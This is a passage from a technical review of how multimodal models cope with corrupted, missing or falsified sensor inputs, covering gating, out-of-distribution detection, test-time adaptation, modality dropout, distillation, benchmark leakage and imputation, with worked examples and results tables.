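The choice between dropping a suspect stream and turning it down matters less than this suggests. In one test over 50 conditions, always turning suspect streams down scored 0.63, the same as the selective method, while always dropping them scored 0.58. Averaged over all 12 combinations of dataset and model, the score rose from 0.64 without intervention to 0.66. Most of the lead over EATA, the best rival method, came from one of the three models.

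### Corrupted pictures and corrupted sound

AlMarri, Liaqat and colleagues (2025), in *RobustA*, tested gating on anomaly detection, which here means finding violent or otherwise abnormal events in videos. They applied eight kinds of corruption to the pictures and eight to the sound in the test videos of XD-Violence, an existing dataset, but kept all the training data clean.

Their baseline joins the picture and sound features end to end. Their own method projects the sound features to the same length as the picture features and trains a single detector on both, one modality at a time. In use, the detector scores pictures and sound separately, and the system takes a weighted average. The weight for each input comes from

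$$\lambda = \frac{0.5}{1 + \exp\!\big(c\,(\ell + x_0)\big)},$$

where ℓ measures how improbable the features are under a model fitted to clean data, and c and x₀ are settings. The more unusual the features, the lower the weight. The system then rescales the two weights so that they add up to 1.

The table shows average precision. A better ranking of abnormal moments above normal ones gives a higher score. Each fault affects all the test videos.

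| Condition | Joined features | Separate scores with gating |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.36 | 80.00 |
| Pictures corrupted (average of 8 types) | 65.61 | 72.36 |
| Pictures removed | 49.50 | 67.15 |
| Sound corrupted (average of 8 types) | 65.94 | 68.56 |
| Sound removed | 69.10 | 72.55 |
| Bit errors in pictures, channel noise in sound | 45.50 | 59.47 |

Both systems did better with any of the eight kinds of corrupted picture than with no picture, so foggy or blurred video still contains useful information. All eight kinds of corrupted sound, however, were worse than no sound. The gated system would have gained about four points by switching the corrupted sound off, which means that its weights for that sound did not fall far enough.

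Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 also hides cases where both inputs are unreliable. If the formula gives 0.45 for clean pictures and 0.15 for bad sound, the final weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If both inputs are bad and get 0.05 each, the final weights are 0.5 and 0.5, the same as for two clean inputs. The robot therefore loses information it could have used to decide to stop.

It is less clear how much gating itself contributes. AlMarri and colleagues report that taking a plain average of separate scores beat the baseline in the three corruptions they compared, and that gating improved on this. The benefit also depends on the underlying model. With a different model, RTFM, the method lowered the score on corrupted sound from 77.44 to 74.21.

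### Recognizing unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is a more general alarm that scores how far a sample lies from the training data, whatever the reason. *General-Purpose Multi-Modal OOD Detection Framework* (2023) distinguishes three reasons in systems with several inputs: the inputs don't match each other, they match but come from a new environment, or a sensor fault has added noise. The right response depends on the reason, which a single score does not identify.

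*MultiOOD* (2024) introduced the first benchmark for detecting unfamiliar clips using several modalities. It draws more than 85,000 clips from five video datasets, with video, optical flow and sound as inputs. Even a simple combination of video and optical flow detected unfamiliar clips much better than either did alone.

*Modality-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Multi-Modal Action Recognition* (Doorenbos, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports the best average results on this benchmark so far. Its networks have one classifier per modality and another that uses all of them. On familiar clips, a weighted sum of the single-modality scores predicts the joint classifier's scores almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.998 in one dataset. The detector learns the weights from these clips, then measures how far the joint classifier's scores depart from this weighted sum. It combines this measure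 with two conventional signals, unusual features and low confidence.

A detector of unfamiliar clips was tested on a network trained on actions from Kinetics-600, with the threshold set so that 95% of familiar clips pass. On average, it also passed 39.7% of clips from four other datasets, compared with 45.9% for the best earlier detector. It passed 63.0% when the unfamiliar clips showed other actions from Kinetics itself.

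Plain disagreement between the modalities was a weak signal. The new measure let through 9.9 and 16.0 percentage points fewer unfamiliar clips in two tests. But the new measure added little to the conventional signals. In two other tests, leaving it out raised the share of unfamiliar clips that passed from 64.0% to 64.8% and from 41.6% to 41.7%.

These results provide little evidence about broken sensors. The benchmark's unfamiliar clips show new actions or come from other datasets, so all the inputs change together. Because optical flow is computed from the video, a dirty lens would spoil both.

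### Adapting without labels

A system can also adjust to a bad input while in use, instead of discounting it. In test-time adaptation, a trained model updates itself on incoming unlabelled data without access to its original training data. *Advances in Multimodal Adaptation and Generalization* (2025) explains that this lack of access distinguishes the method from ordinary domain adaptation.

Without labels, the model needs another target. Tent, an early method, minimizes the entropy of the predictions,

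$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of class k. A prediction of 0.6 against 0.4 has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 0.9 against 0.1 has 0.33, so training pushes the model towards confident answers. This helps if most answers are already right. But H does not depend on the true class, so a wrong answer becomes more confident too. A model that gives the same class for every input with complete certainty reaches the minimum of zero. *Analytic Continual Test-Time Adaptation for Multi-Modality Corruption* (2024) describes how wrong predictions can mislead the updates until the model collapses. Tent tries to limit this risk by changing only the normalization layers.

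Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Test-time Adaption against Multi-modal Reliability Bias*, pointed out that a fault in one modality changes how much information that modality carries relative to the others. Their method, READ, therefore updates the attention layer that combines the modalities, so that the model can rely more on the more reliable input. Its loss also gives confident predictions more influence than noisy ones.

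*Calibrating Multimodal Test-Time Adaptation under Reliability and Availability Modality Shifts* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdaPGC, a method that keeps a running estimate of each class's features in the test data and uses it to correct the model's predictions. AdaPGC also compares the prediction from each single modality with the joint prediction. It treats the modality whose prediction differs more from the joint one as less reliable, and pulls that modality's features towards those of the other.

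They tested ten adaptation methods on two video datasets with sound, Kinetics50 and VGGSound. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the methods, averaged over 15 kinds of picture corruption, six kinds of sound corruption or 15 patterns of missing inputs.

| Test | No adaptation | Tent | READ | AdaPGC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics50, pictures corrupted | 59.9 | 59.4 | 62.5 | 66.7 |
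| Kinetics50, sound corrupted | 69.3 | 69.6 | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| Kinetics50, inputs missing | 64.9 | 65.1 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| VGGSound, pictures corrupted | 56.0 | 55.8 | 56.9 | 57.7 |
| VGGSound, sound corrupted | 25.6 | 4.5 | 32.4 | 37.5 |
| VGGSound, inputs missing | 47.6 | 44.3 | 44.4 | 48.1 |

Tent's 4.5% accuracy on VGGSound shows how much harm adaptation can do. Sound is the more informative input in this dataset, since accuracy without adaptation was 32.8% when nine in ten clips had no sound and 53.3% when nine in ten had no picture. With corrupted sound, three quarters of the predictions were wrong before adaptation, and Tent trained on every prediction. On Kinetics50, most predictions were still correct with corrupted sound, and Tent improved accuracy slightly. Low initial accuracy doesn't fully explain Tent's failures, though. When the Kinetics50 pictures had noise, Tent barely changed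 accuracy, from 46.8% to 46.3%, but when they had fog, it lowered accuracy from 46.7% to 34.9%.

Missing inputs also caused trouble for more recent methods. On VGGSound, all nine earlier methods scored lower than the unadapted model, and AdaPGC gained just 0.5 points. With nine in ten sounds missing, READ scored 18.0%, against 32.8% for the unadapted model. AdaPGC also used a setting ten times larger for corrupted inputs than for missing ones, so its designers had to know which problem to expect.

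Its method for finding the less reliable modality did better than chance for every type of corruption, which is a modest standard with only two candidates. Because the method uses the joint prediction as its reference, it can pick the wrong one. If a model relies almost entirely on one sensor, its joint prediction follows that sensor even when that sensor is faulty, so the healthy sensor looks like the unreliable one.

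Faults in several inputs are even harder to handle. Wang, Lyu and Ding (2025) observe in *Partition-Then-Adapt* that most existing methods assume a shift in one modality and often fail when several shift at once. Their method averaged 0.64 in Mohapatra and colleagues' tests on wearables, the same as no adaptation. No method collapsed in those tests. This may be because each model was reset after every batch, which stops errors from building up, whereas Li and colleagues let the changes accumulate.

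Without labels, an operator cannot easily tell whether a model has adapted successfully or collapsed, because its confidence rises in both cases. Testing the model on a small labelled sample from the new conditions would show which has happened.

### New surroundings, few labels and a lost input

Test-time adaptation needs data from the new setting before it can help, whereas domain generalization takes place entirely during training. MBZUAI's *Training multimodal AI with limited labels* (2026), a university's account of its own researchers' work, describes a domain generalization method that must also handle mostly unlabeled training data and inputs that may disappear in use. According to this account, leading methods for each separate problem did badly when the problems were combined.

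The method trains on a joint prediction as if it were a label when that prediction is confident and a confident prediction from video or sound alone agrees with it. It keeps the other samples, but with a loss that tolerates more errors. It also stores an average feature for each class, modality and training environment, and pulls new samples towards the matching averages. For use when an input is missing, it learns translators that estimate one modality's features from the other's.

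With five labelled examples per class, the system recognized just under 40% of kitchen actions, compared with about 37% for the best alternative. When video was missing, translation beat a simple substitute by roughly six points. According to the paper, these improvements are too small to be conclusive.

Agreement between video and sound is a reasonable basis for training labels as long as their errors are independent. In a kitchen with unfamiliar sights and sounds, both may indicate the same wrong action, which the system would then learn. The translators don't protect against false readings either, because they would turn corrupted sound into corrupted video features.

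### Deliberately falsified readings

An attacker who controls only one sensor can mislead a system that has several. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) tested action recognition, object detection for driving and sentiment analysis, each with three modalities, and found that standard models were vulnerable to a worst-case change in any single modality.

Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, show with a linear model why redundancy alone gives no protection. Let the answer be

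$$y = \beta_1 z_1 + \beta_2 z_2 + \beta_3 z_3,$$

where only the first sensor measures $z_1$, only the second measures $z_2$, and both measure $z_3$. A model can take the shared part from either sensor, with any weights that satisfy $g_1 + g_2 = \beta_3$. Every such split is perfect on clean data, so ordinary training has no reason to prefer a safe one. If noise with variance 1 then enters sensor i, the squared error is $\beta_i^2 + g_i^2$.

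With values of 1, 2 and 4 for the three β's, the possible splits compare as follows:

| Weights on the shared part | Error, first sensor noisy | Error, second sensor noisy | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 4 | 1.00 | 20.00 | 20.00 |
| 2 and 2 | 5.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| 2.375 and 1.625 | 6.64 | 6.64 | 6.64 |

The last split has the lowest worst case. It takes slightly more of the shared part from the first sensor because the second already has more influence through the part only it measures.

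Kim and Ghosh turned this idea into a training method. It alternates clean samples with samples in which one sensor is noisy, always choosing the sensor whose noise does the most damage. They tested it on a car detector that uses a camera and lidar. For easy cases, the detector's average precision was 76.41 on clean data and 47.41 with random noise in the more damaging sensor. Training with noise in both sensors at once raised the noisy-data score to 61.53. Training on the worse single sensor raised it to 71.65 and barely changed the clean-data score (76.28). For moderately difficult cases, however, this training lowered the clean-data score from 72.74 to 67.10.

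Random noise is a weaker test than a change designed to cause the most harm. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* proposes a fusion step that uses the consistency between modalities to defend against such changes, and reports better robustness without worse results on clean data. A consistency check works only on information the sensors share, which is $z_3$ in Kim and Ghosh's model. If an attacker falsifies what the second sensor reports about $z_2$, no other reading contradicts it.

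## Training models on incomplete sets of sensors

Kim and Ghosh made their car detector more robust by training it with noise in one sensor at a time. Modality dropout applies the same idea to sensors that deliver nothing. It removes inputs at random during training, so that the model learns to work without them. One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a sample with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_M$ and the right answer y.
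2. Draw an availability pattern m from a distribution chosen in advance, and draw again if the pattern contains no inputs at all.
3. Replace each input that has $m_i = 0$ with the placeholder ⊥. In a transformer, also mask its tokens so that the other tokens ignore them.
4. Predict y from the remaining inputs, with m as an extra input if the design uses availability flags.
5. Compute the usual loss and update the weights.

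A sample gets a new pattern each time it comes up, so one complete recording can provide training for many patterns. Over many steps, the model minimizes

$$\sum_m P_{\text{train}}(m)\, L_m,$$

where $L_m$ is its average loss with pattern m. By choosing $P_{\text{train}}$, the designer decides how much each pattern counts.

Sui and colleagues retrained their models on a mix of complete samples and samples with blank images, which is in effect modality dropout with two patterns. After retraining, the cross-attention model did much better when the image was missing and slightly worse when it had both inputs. The two-sensor estimator shows how such a trade-off arises.

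### Dropout in the two-sensor estimator

Suppose a share q of the training samples has both readings, and the rest have one reading and a zero, with either sensor equally likely to be missing. Both sensors then get the same weight w, and the average error is

$$q\,(1 - 4w + 5w^2) + (1-q)\,(1 - 2w + 1.5w^2).$$

The minimum is at $w = (2 + 2q)/(3 + 7q)$.

| Training samples with both readings | Weight | Error with both sensors | Error with one sensor |
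|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 90% | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| 0% | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

The model uses the same weight whether it has one sensor or two, so the share of complete samples in training determines which case the weight suits better. Reducing that share from 100% to 50% lowers the one-sensor error by 0.04 and raises the two-sensor error by 0.02. Reducing it further to 20% lowers the one-sensor error by another 0.04 but raises the two-sensor error by another 0.09.

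With an availability flag, the model can learn to weight each reading by 0.4 when there are two and by 2/3 when there is only one. This gives errors of 0.20 and 0.33, the lowest possible in each case. The model no longer has to compromise between the two cases, so the sampling rate only affects how much training data each pattern gets.

However, the flag must be able to change the weights. Adding it to the linear estimate as another term would achieve nothing, because the correct estimate averages zero whether or not a sensor is missing. A deep network can sometimes do without a flag. For example, a real camera almost never produces a perfectly black image, so the network can treat one as a sign that the camera is missing. But a touch sensor may read zero whenever the gripper is empty, so the network can't tell from a zero whether the sensor has failed.

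Masking achieves nearly as much as the flag. A masked attention layer averages over the tokens that are present, so a simple version of the estimator multiplies the average of the available readings by a constant k. Training with equal shares of one and two readings gives k = 0.73, with errors of 0.21 and 0.34. In this example, a more elaborate method could improve on the mask by less than 0.01. (The example suits averaging, because the two sensors are equally good.)

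Training a model to cope with the loss of one sensor can make the loss of another more damaging. Suppose a designer expects only the second sensor to fail, and so removes it from half of the training samples but never removes the first. Without a flag, the weights become 0.57 and 0.29. The error without the second sensor falls from 0.44 to 0.35, but the error without the first rises from 0.44 to 0.55.

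When a model has many inputs, dropping each one independently makes some combinations of missing inputs much more common than others. At a drop rate of 30%, the complete set appears in 24% of samples if there are four inputs, but in less than 3% if there are ten. With ten inputs, a particular sensor is the only one working in about one of every 73,000 samples. Drawing the number of missing inputs first, and then which ones, gives the designer more control over how often each case appears.

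Removing sensor data at random cannot reproduce failures caused by particular conditions, such as glare. If the kitchen robot's recordings were all made in ordinary light, deleting the scene camera's images does not add the reflections that glare will cause in the wrist camera's images.

### Where other methods intervene

The survey by Wu and colleagues sorts methods for missing inputs into four types:

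| Type | What it changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Modality imputation | the input data | zeros, copies from similar samples, generated data |
| Representation-focused | the features | aligning features across modalities, estimating absent features |
| Architecture-focused | the model's design | attention masks, distillation, graph networks, multimodal language models |
| Model combinations | the number of models or the way they train | separate training for each pattern, ensembles, schedulers that call modules as needed |

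The survey groups the first two types as data processing and the last two as strategy design. The types are loosely defined and can overlap. Replacing a missing input with zeros counts as imputation, although it doesn't estimate the missing data, and a transformer trained with zeros and a mask would fit two types. Many newer systems build on modality dropout and combine several of these ideas.

### Prompts, adapters and generated weights

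Developers can adapt a large pretrained transformer to each combination of available sensors without retraining all its weights. One way is to train a separate prompt for each combination. Each prompt is a short list of vectors that the model processes along with the input tokens. Lee, Tsai and colleagues proposed such prompts for missing inputs in 2023.

*Robult* (Nguyen, Kamboj and Do, 2025) tested this method with labels for only 5% of the training samples. On Food-101, the prompted model recognized 43.2% of dishes from photo and text together, but only 15.1% from text alone and 11.1% from the photo alone. Models trained on just one input reached 32.1% with text and 29.6% with photos. This is probably not a fair test of prompts, because every training sample in this comparison had both photo and text. Unless the training run also simulated missing inputs, there were no samples to train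 the prompts for incomplete inputs.

Adapters change the layers themselves. A low-rank adapter keeps a layer's matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving W + BA. If the layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, W has a million entries, while a rank-4 adapter has 8,000, or 0.8% of that. A scale-and-shift adapter is even smaller because it only multiplies each feature by one learned number and adds another. In the two-sensor example, multiplying the remaining weight of 0.4 by 5/3 gives 2/3, which removes all of the avoidable error.

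In *Robust Multimodal Learning With Heterogeneous and Missing Modalities*, Reza (2026) inserted both kinds of adapter after each layer of the encoders and the fusion block, which added less than 1% to the number of parameters. The adapters reduced the drop in performance from missing inputs in several tasks, including image segmentation and action recognition. They also made the features computed from incomplete inputs more similar to those from complete inputs. A dedicated model still did better on one dataset, MFNet. The original weights stay frozen, so an engineer can switch the adapters off when all the sensors work and get exactly the original performance.

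A third option is a hypernetwork, a small network that generates weights for a larger one. *Tackling Dual-stage Missing Modalities in Brain Tumor Segmentation via Robust Modality Reconstruction* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues) uses one to outline tumours from up to four types of MRI scan, which can occur in 15 combinations. The system writes a sentence listing the available scans, and CLIP's text encoder turns the sentence into features. The hypernetwork combines these features with a summary of the scans to generate the weights for several layers. Because the same hypernetwork generates the weights for every combination, what it learns from one can help with another.

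### Experts chosen by pattern

A mixture of experts contains several parallel subnetworks and uses only some of them for each input. Flex-MoE, a 2024 system for diagnosing disease, activates a specific set of experts for each availability pattern. This reduces the conflict in the flagless estimator, where one weight was used for two situations.

Training on incomplete sets of sensors requires more data. Zhao and colleagues point out that Flex-MoE requires enough complete samples for training. One of their datasets has 285 patients. If each patient had only one of the 15 patterns of available scans, there would be an average of 19 patients per pattern. Complete sets of scans avoid this shortage because modality dropout can turn each set into all 15 patterns.

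MoMKE assigns an expert to each modality instead of each pattern, which requires fewer experts. *ModalImmune* (Fu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares it with six other existing methods on CMU-MOSI, a set of 2,199 video clips of people expressing opinions. The task is to tell positive from negative opinions using text, voice and face. Over the six incomplete combinations of these inputs, MoMKE averaged 72.0%. The other methods averaged between 68.5% and 75.4%, three below MoMKE and three above.

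### Shared and modality-specific features

ShaSpec (2023) separates features that several modalities can supply from those that only one can. The two kinds roughly correspond to redundant and unique information. All modalities pass through a shared encoder, which learns what they have in common, and each also has its own encoder. If an input is missing, the model uses the shared features of the other inputs in its place.

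Robult, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, adds a branch that takes all the inputs at once. During training, an alignment loss pulls the shared features of each single input towards the features from this branch. With alignment alone, a network can discard a detail in the picture that the text never mentions, because this makes the two easier to match, even though the detail would be useful when only the picture is available. Each modality therefore also has a module for its own features, and a second loss requires the shared and specific features together to reconstruct the encoder's original output.

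Trained with 5% of the labels, Robult classified 43.5% of the Food-101 dishes correctly from text alone, close to its 44.6% with both inputs and well above the text specialist's 32.1%. On Hateful Memes, its AUROC was 62.3 with text alone and 59.6 with pictures alone. Removing the reconstruction loss lowered these scores to 59.0 and 58.2, so the modality-specific features contributed.

The comparison favours Robult because the specialists learned only from the labelled 5% of samples, while Robult also used the unlabelled pairs. The baselines may also have been poorly trained, since the one that received both inputs scored 13.8% on Food-101, less than half the score of the text-only baseline.

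### Learning from a teacher with all the sensors

In distillation, a teacher model receives all the inputs and a student model receives only some. The student learns to match the teacher's predictions or features, usually in addition to the true labels.

In the two-sensor example, the teacher outputs $0.4(x_1 + x_2)$, and the student receives only $x_1$. For a given $x_1$, the teacher's output averages $\tfrac{2}{3}x_1$, so a student that imitates the teacher learns a weight of 2/3. It would learn the same weight from the true signal, so distillation doesn't help when labelled data is unlimited.

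Training the student on the teacher's output can help when data are limited, because that output is a less noisy target than the true signal. Given $x_1$, the true signal has a variance of 0.33 around the student's best prediction, while the teacher's output has a variance of 0.13. The student therefore needs about 40% as many samples to estimate its weight with the same precision. The teacher can also supply targets for unlabelled recordings. These benefits depend on a good teacher, since the student also copies the teacher's mistakes.

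Robult's alignment loss works much like distillation, and the branch that receives all the inputs acts as the teacher. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the part of this loss that uses unlabelled samples, AUROC on Hateful Memes fell from 62.3 to 57.6 with text alone and from 59.6 to 56.6 with pictures alone.

A full-input teacher is harder to use when the training data are incomplete. Zhao and colleagues first reconstruct the missing scans and give the completed set to the teacher. The student gets only the real scans, minus some that modality dropout removes, and learns to match the teacher's features at several depths. Training directly on the completed scans gave worse results because the reconstructed scans had lower quality than the real ones. After training, only the student is used. The paper reports consistent improvements over earlier methods on two brain-tumour datasets, with 285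 and 369 patients.

### Deliberately disrupting one modality

Ordinary modality dropout removes inputs without regard to how much the model relies on them. Fu and colleagues' ModalImmune disrupts one modality in about a fifth of the training batches and tends to choose the one that matters most. It measures how much the loss changes when each modality is absent. A bandit algorithm then chooses some modalities because they have a large effect and others because they have not been tried enough.

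In a disrupted batch, the fusion step leaves out the chosen modality, as in modality dropout. An extra loss pushes that modality's features towards random noise of similar size. Fu and colleagues argue that this teaches the model to ignore a harmful input. But in their formulas, the fusion step never receives the noise-like features, so it is hard to see how it could learn to ignore them.

On CMU-MOSI, ModalImmune averaged 81.5% over the six incomplete combinations, compared with 75.4% for the best existing method. But it also led by 4.7 points when no input was missing (92.1% against 87.4%), so much of its advantage may come from a stronger model overall. The paper's ablation table has no version without the disruption and none with ordinary modality dropout. Accuracy stayed between 81.3% and 81.7% as the weight of the disruptive loss varied from 0.1 to 1.0. One table also misstates the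 average of seven scores as 82.6%, when it is 84.1%. The paper is therefore weak evidence that destroying features works better than removing inputs.

### Nineteen methods against a simple transformer

Comparisons like these are hard to interpret because the researchers who propose a method also choose its settings, which methods to compare it with and often how to split the data. In *Fusion or Confusion?*, Rheude, Eils and Wild (2025) rebuilt 19 published multimodal methods and tested them under the same conditions. None of the papers they surveyed reported systematic tuning of the methods' settings or tests for statistical significance, and only 21% gave error bars.

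The nine datasets have between 2,199 and 488,131 samples and between two and 23 modalities. The largest comes from the UK Biobank, a long-term health study, and includes blood tests, genetic risk scores and questionnaires. Its task is to predict which participants will die within ten years.

The baseline, SimBaMM, is deliberately simple. Each modality has its own encoder, a linear layer brings the features to a common size, and a transformer combines them and masks absent inputs. One version uses a single token per modality and another uses several. It has no reconstruction, no alignment loss and no special weights for particular patterns of missing inputs.

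The protocol has four main parts:

- All methods use the same encoders for a given dataset and, where possible, the same optimizer and initial weights.
- An automated search chooses the settings, with 500 runs for SimBaMM and then 100 for each other method, starting from the basic settings that suited SimBaMM.
- Each test uses five-fold cross-validation, in which no person appears in both the training and the test data.
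- A Bayesian model compares the methods over all datasets and counts differences of less than one percentage point as practically equal.

No method reliably beat the single-token baseline. Coupled Mamba came closest, with a 30% probability of being better by more than one point, 67% of being practically equal and 3% of being worse. With a threshold of half a point, its probability of being better rises to 64%, so it may have a small real advantage. However, it took 254 seconds per round of training on one dataset, compared with 12 for the baseline. SimBaMM itself did not reliably beat the best single modality.

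### Results with missing inputs

This statistical comparison leaves out IMDer, MMP and ShaSpec, the three methods designed for missing inputs. IMDer generates the missing features with a diffusion model, and MMP estimates them by projection. Rheude and colleagues compare these three methods with SimBaMM separately. The first four rows of the table show AUROC and the others show accuracy, both as percentages.

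| Dataset | IMDer | MMP | ShaSpec | SimBaMM, one token | SimBaMM, several tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC HAIM | 69.0 | 66.1 | 68.6 | 65.6 | 66.0 |
| MIMIC Symile | 62.7 | 58.2 | 58.2 | 59.3 | 62.6 |
| INSPECT | 63.9 | 62.9 | 63.5 | 63.8 | – |
| UK Biobank | 79.7 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 79.6 | – |
| CMU-MOSI | 28.1 | 24.5 | 28.9 | 26.8 | 30.3 |
| CMU-MOSEI | 42.7 | 27.6 | 34.9 | 37.7 | 41.7 |
| CH-SIMS | 45.4 | 42.0 | 48.1 | 47.2 | 51.2 |
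| CH-SIMS 2 | 39.5 | 35.9 | 42.2 | 40.6 | 40.9 |
| Crema-D | 68.4 | 65.5 | 60.5 | 63.8 | – |

IMDer has the highest score on five of the nine datasets, though two of these leads are under 0.1 points. Its clear leads on HAIM and Crema-D offset its losses elsewhere, so its average over all nine is within 0.1 points of SimBaMM's (with several tokens where that version exists). This average is crude because the datasets use different measures, but it shows no general advantage for IMDer. On Symile, IMDer needed 14 times as long per round of training and 33 times as much computation as SimBaMM with several tokens.

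The UK Biobank row is especially relevant because the gaps in its data occurred naturally. The four methods score within 0.3 points of each other and about four points above the best single modality, which scores 75.6. Combining inputs clearly helped here, but the way of handling the gaps made little difference.

Rheude and colleagues also varied the missing rate on Symile, which has laboratory results, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms (ECGs) from intensive-care patients. A rate of 15% means that 15% of patients lack exactly one of the three inputs and another 15% lack exactly two. The three specialized methods and SimBaMM did about equally well at the different rates.

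However, this dataset is a weak test of robustness. The ECG alone had an AUROC of 49.6, no better than guessing, and the laboratory results alone reached 56.0. The X-ray alone reached 64.5, slightly more than SimBaMM did with all three inputs. Losing the ECG therefore barely affects performance, and no method can predict well without the X-ray, so a better method has little room to outperform the others.

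### Models that have already seen the missing data

Rheude and colleagues also found a problem in how some researchers simulate missing inputs. IMDer's public code comes with instructions to start from weights trained on the complete dataset and then continue training on the same dataset with inputs removed, so the model has already learned from the data that are supposed to be missing.

To avoid this, Rheude and colleagues chose each sample's missing inputs before training and kept them hidden throughout. They did not measure how much the earlier practice raises scores.

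Whether it is wrong to train on complete data first depends on what the score is used to claim. A robot maker with complete recordings can reasonably use all of them to prepare for a camera that fails later. But a hospital whose past patients lack some scans cannot do this, so a score obtained that way would be too optimistic for it.

Other forms of leakage had large effects. On Crema-D, a set of emotional speech videos, the official code for two methods used the same speakers in training and testing and used the test data to pick the best version of the model. After Rheude and colleagues corrected both problems, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 67.3% for one method and from 76.6% to 65.9% for the other. These drops of about ten points are larger than most gains that papers report for new ways of handling missing inputs.

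### Where specialized methods may still help

All 19 methods in the study process each modality separately before combining them (which Rheude and colleagues call late fusion), and only three are designed to handle missing inputs. The study excludes vision-language models, large-scale pretraining and distillation. It also doesn't test mixtures of experts, or prompts and adapters for particular patterns of missing inputs. It therefore provides no direct evidence on most of the refinements described above.

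The tuning may also favour SimBaMM. Rheude and colleagues gave it five times as many search runs as each other method and reused its basic settings for the others. They acknowledge this possible bias and checked it for one method, AUG, by searching almost all of its settings independently. The conclusions did not change. Some methods may also have performed worse because they were adapted to tasks and numbers of modalities they were not designed for.

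Specialized methods are most justified when a masked transformer cannot use all the available information or when retraining is too expensive. Robult's reported gains come from a setting with many unlabelled recordings and few labels, and distillation can use such recordings too. Adapters suit cases where a large model already works well with complete inputs and its owner does not want to retrain it. In each of these cases, a fair comparison would give the masked transformer the same recordings and as much tuning as the specialized method.

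The simple transformer could probably be improved as well. In Rheude and colleagues' simulations, each training sample had the same inputs available in every round. Modality dropout would have shown the model many different patterns of missing inputs from the same complete samples, without adding parameters.

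## Reconstructing the missing input

Reconstruction, or imputation, gives a model an estimate of what the missing sensor would have delivered, whereas modality dropout trains the model to work without that input. If the kitchen robot loses its wrist camera, software could generate an image of the gripper from the scene camera's view and the joint positions, then pass it to the policy in place of the real one. MINT, a robot policy, uses predicted camera views of this kind.

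### What an estimate can add

Suppose a generator g computes a substitute for the second reading from the first, $\hat{x}_2 = g(x_1, u)$, where u stands for any random numbers it uses. These numbers have nothing to do with the answer Y, so

$$I(X_1, \hat{X}_2; Y) = I(X_1; Y).$$

Processing a sensor reading cannot add information about the answer, a result known as the data-processing inequality. If a kettle blocks part of the scene camera's view, a generated view from behind the kettle may show a cup, but that image is not evidence that a cup is there.

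Filling in the missing input can still help, because models often fail to use the information they have. A network trained only on complete samples handles a realistic substitute better than a blank. The generator can also learn how the sensors relate to each other from unlabelled recordings, like the map in Lu's procedure. The task model may then need no retraining.

Earlier frames contain information that the current readings lack. Suppose the second sensor has just failed, and the signal's current value has a correlation of 0.9 with its value when that sensor last gave a reading. Optimally combining that old reading with the first sensor's current one gives an error of 0.24, compared with 0.33 for the current reading alone. If the correlation has dropped to 0.5, the combined error is 0.31.

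Wu and colleagues describe a simple version, Frame-Repeat, which replaces dropped video frames with past ones. In the example, repeating the old reading at its usual weight of 0.4 gives an error of 0.25 when the correlation is 0.9 and 0.44 when it is 0.5. A frozen camera also repeats an old frame, but Frame-Repeat does so deliberately, and its software has access to the frame's age.

### Filling in the second reading

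Without memory, the generator has only $x_1$. The expected second reading is then $\tfrac{2}{3}x_1$, because the two readings have a covariance of 1 and the first has a variance of 1.5. With the usual weights, the estimate becomes

$$0.4\,x_1 + 0.4 \times \tfrac{2}{3}\,x_1 = \tfrac{2}{3}\,x_1,$$

which is exactly what an engineer designing for one sensor would have chosen. The substitute has removed the whole avoidable error without any change to the estimator.

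A generator could also draw one plausible reading at random. Real second readings scatter around $\tfrac{2}{3}x_1$ with a variance of 0.83, and a realistic draw must scatter the same way. This scatter adds 0.4² × 0.83 = 0.13 to the error.

| Substitute for the second reading | Error |
|---|---|
| Expected reading, given the first | 0.33 |
| Zero | 0.44 |
| One random draw, given the first | 0.47 |
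| Five such draws, with the estimates averaged | 0.36 |
| Many such draws, with the estimates averaged | 0.33 |
| One random draw that ignores the first reading | 0.68 |

The single draw is more realistic than the expected reading, which varies much less than real readings do, but it is less useful than a zero. In the last row, the generator's readings look normal but are unrelated to the scene, so the error is the same as for a sensor that froze long ago.

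All these figures assume that the sensor fails by chance. Suppose a range sensor measures distances spread evenly between 0 and 10 metres, but returns nothing beyond 8. Its recorded readings average 4 metres, while the missing ones average 9. *Simple Imputation Rules for Prediction with Missing Data* (2021) analyses a case of this kind, in which filling in the mean before fitting a linear model is no longer the best choice.

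### Why the mean fails in nonlinear models

With a linear estimator, filling in the expected reading gives the same result as averaging the estimates over many draws. *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (Josse, Prost and Varoquaux, 2019) gives a short nonlinear example in which the results differ. An input X is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the value to predict is X² plus noise. If X is missing and the model receives its mean of 1/2 instead, it predicts 1/4. The best prediction is the average of X², which is 1/3.

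Averaging the model's predictions over many draws avoids the problem. If $f^*$ is the best predictor for complete inputs, Josse and colleagues prove that the best predictor without the second input is

$$f(x_1) = \mathbb{E}\big[f^*(x_1, X_2) \mid x_1\big],$$

provided that the draws follow the true distribution and that the failure depends only on inputs that are always present. In practice, the model has to run once per draw, and the generator's distribution is only approximately right.

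Averaging a robot's movements over many draws of the missing input can also send it to the wrong place. If the cup is equally likely to be at the left or right edge of the table, the average movement takes the gripper to the middle, where there is no cup. Averaging the predicted probabilities instead correctly gives 50% for each edge.

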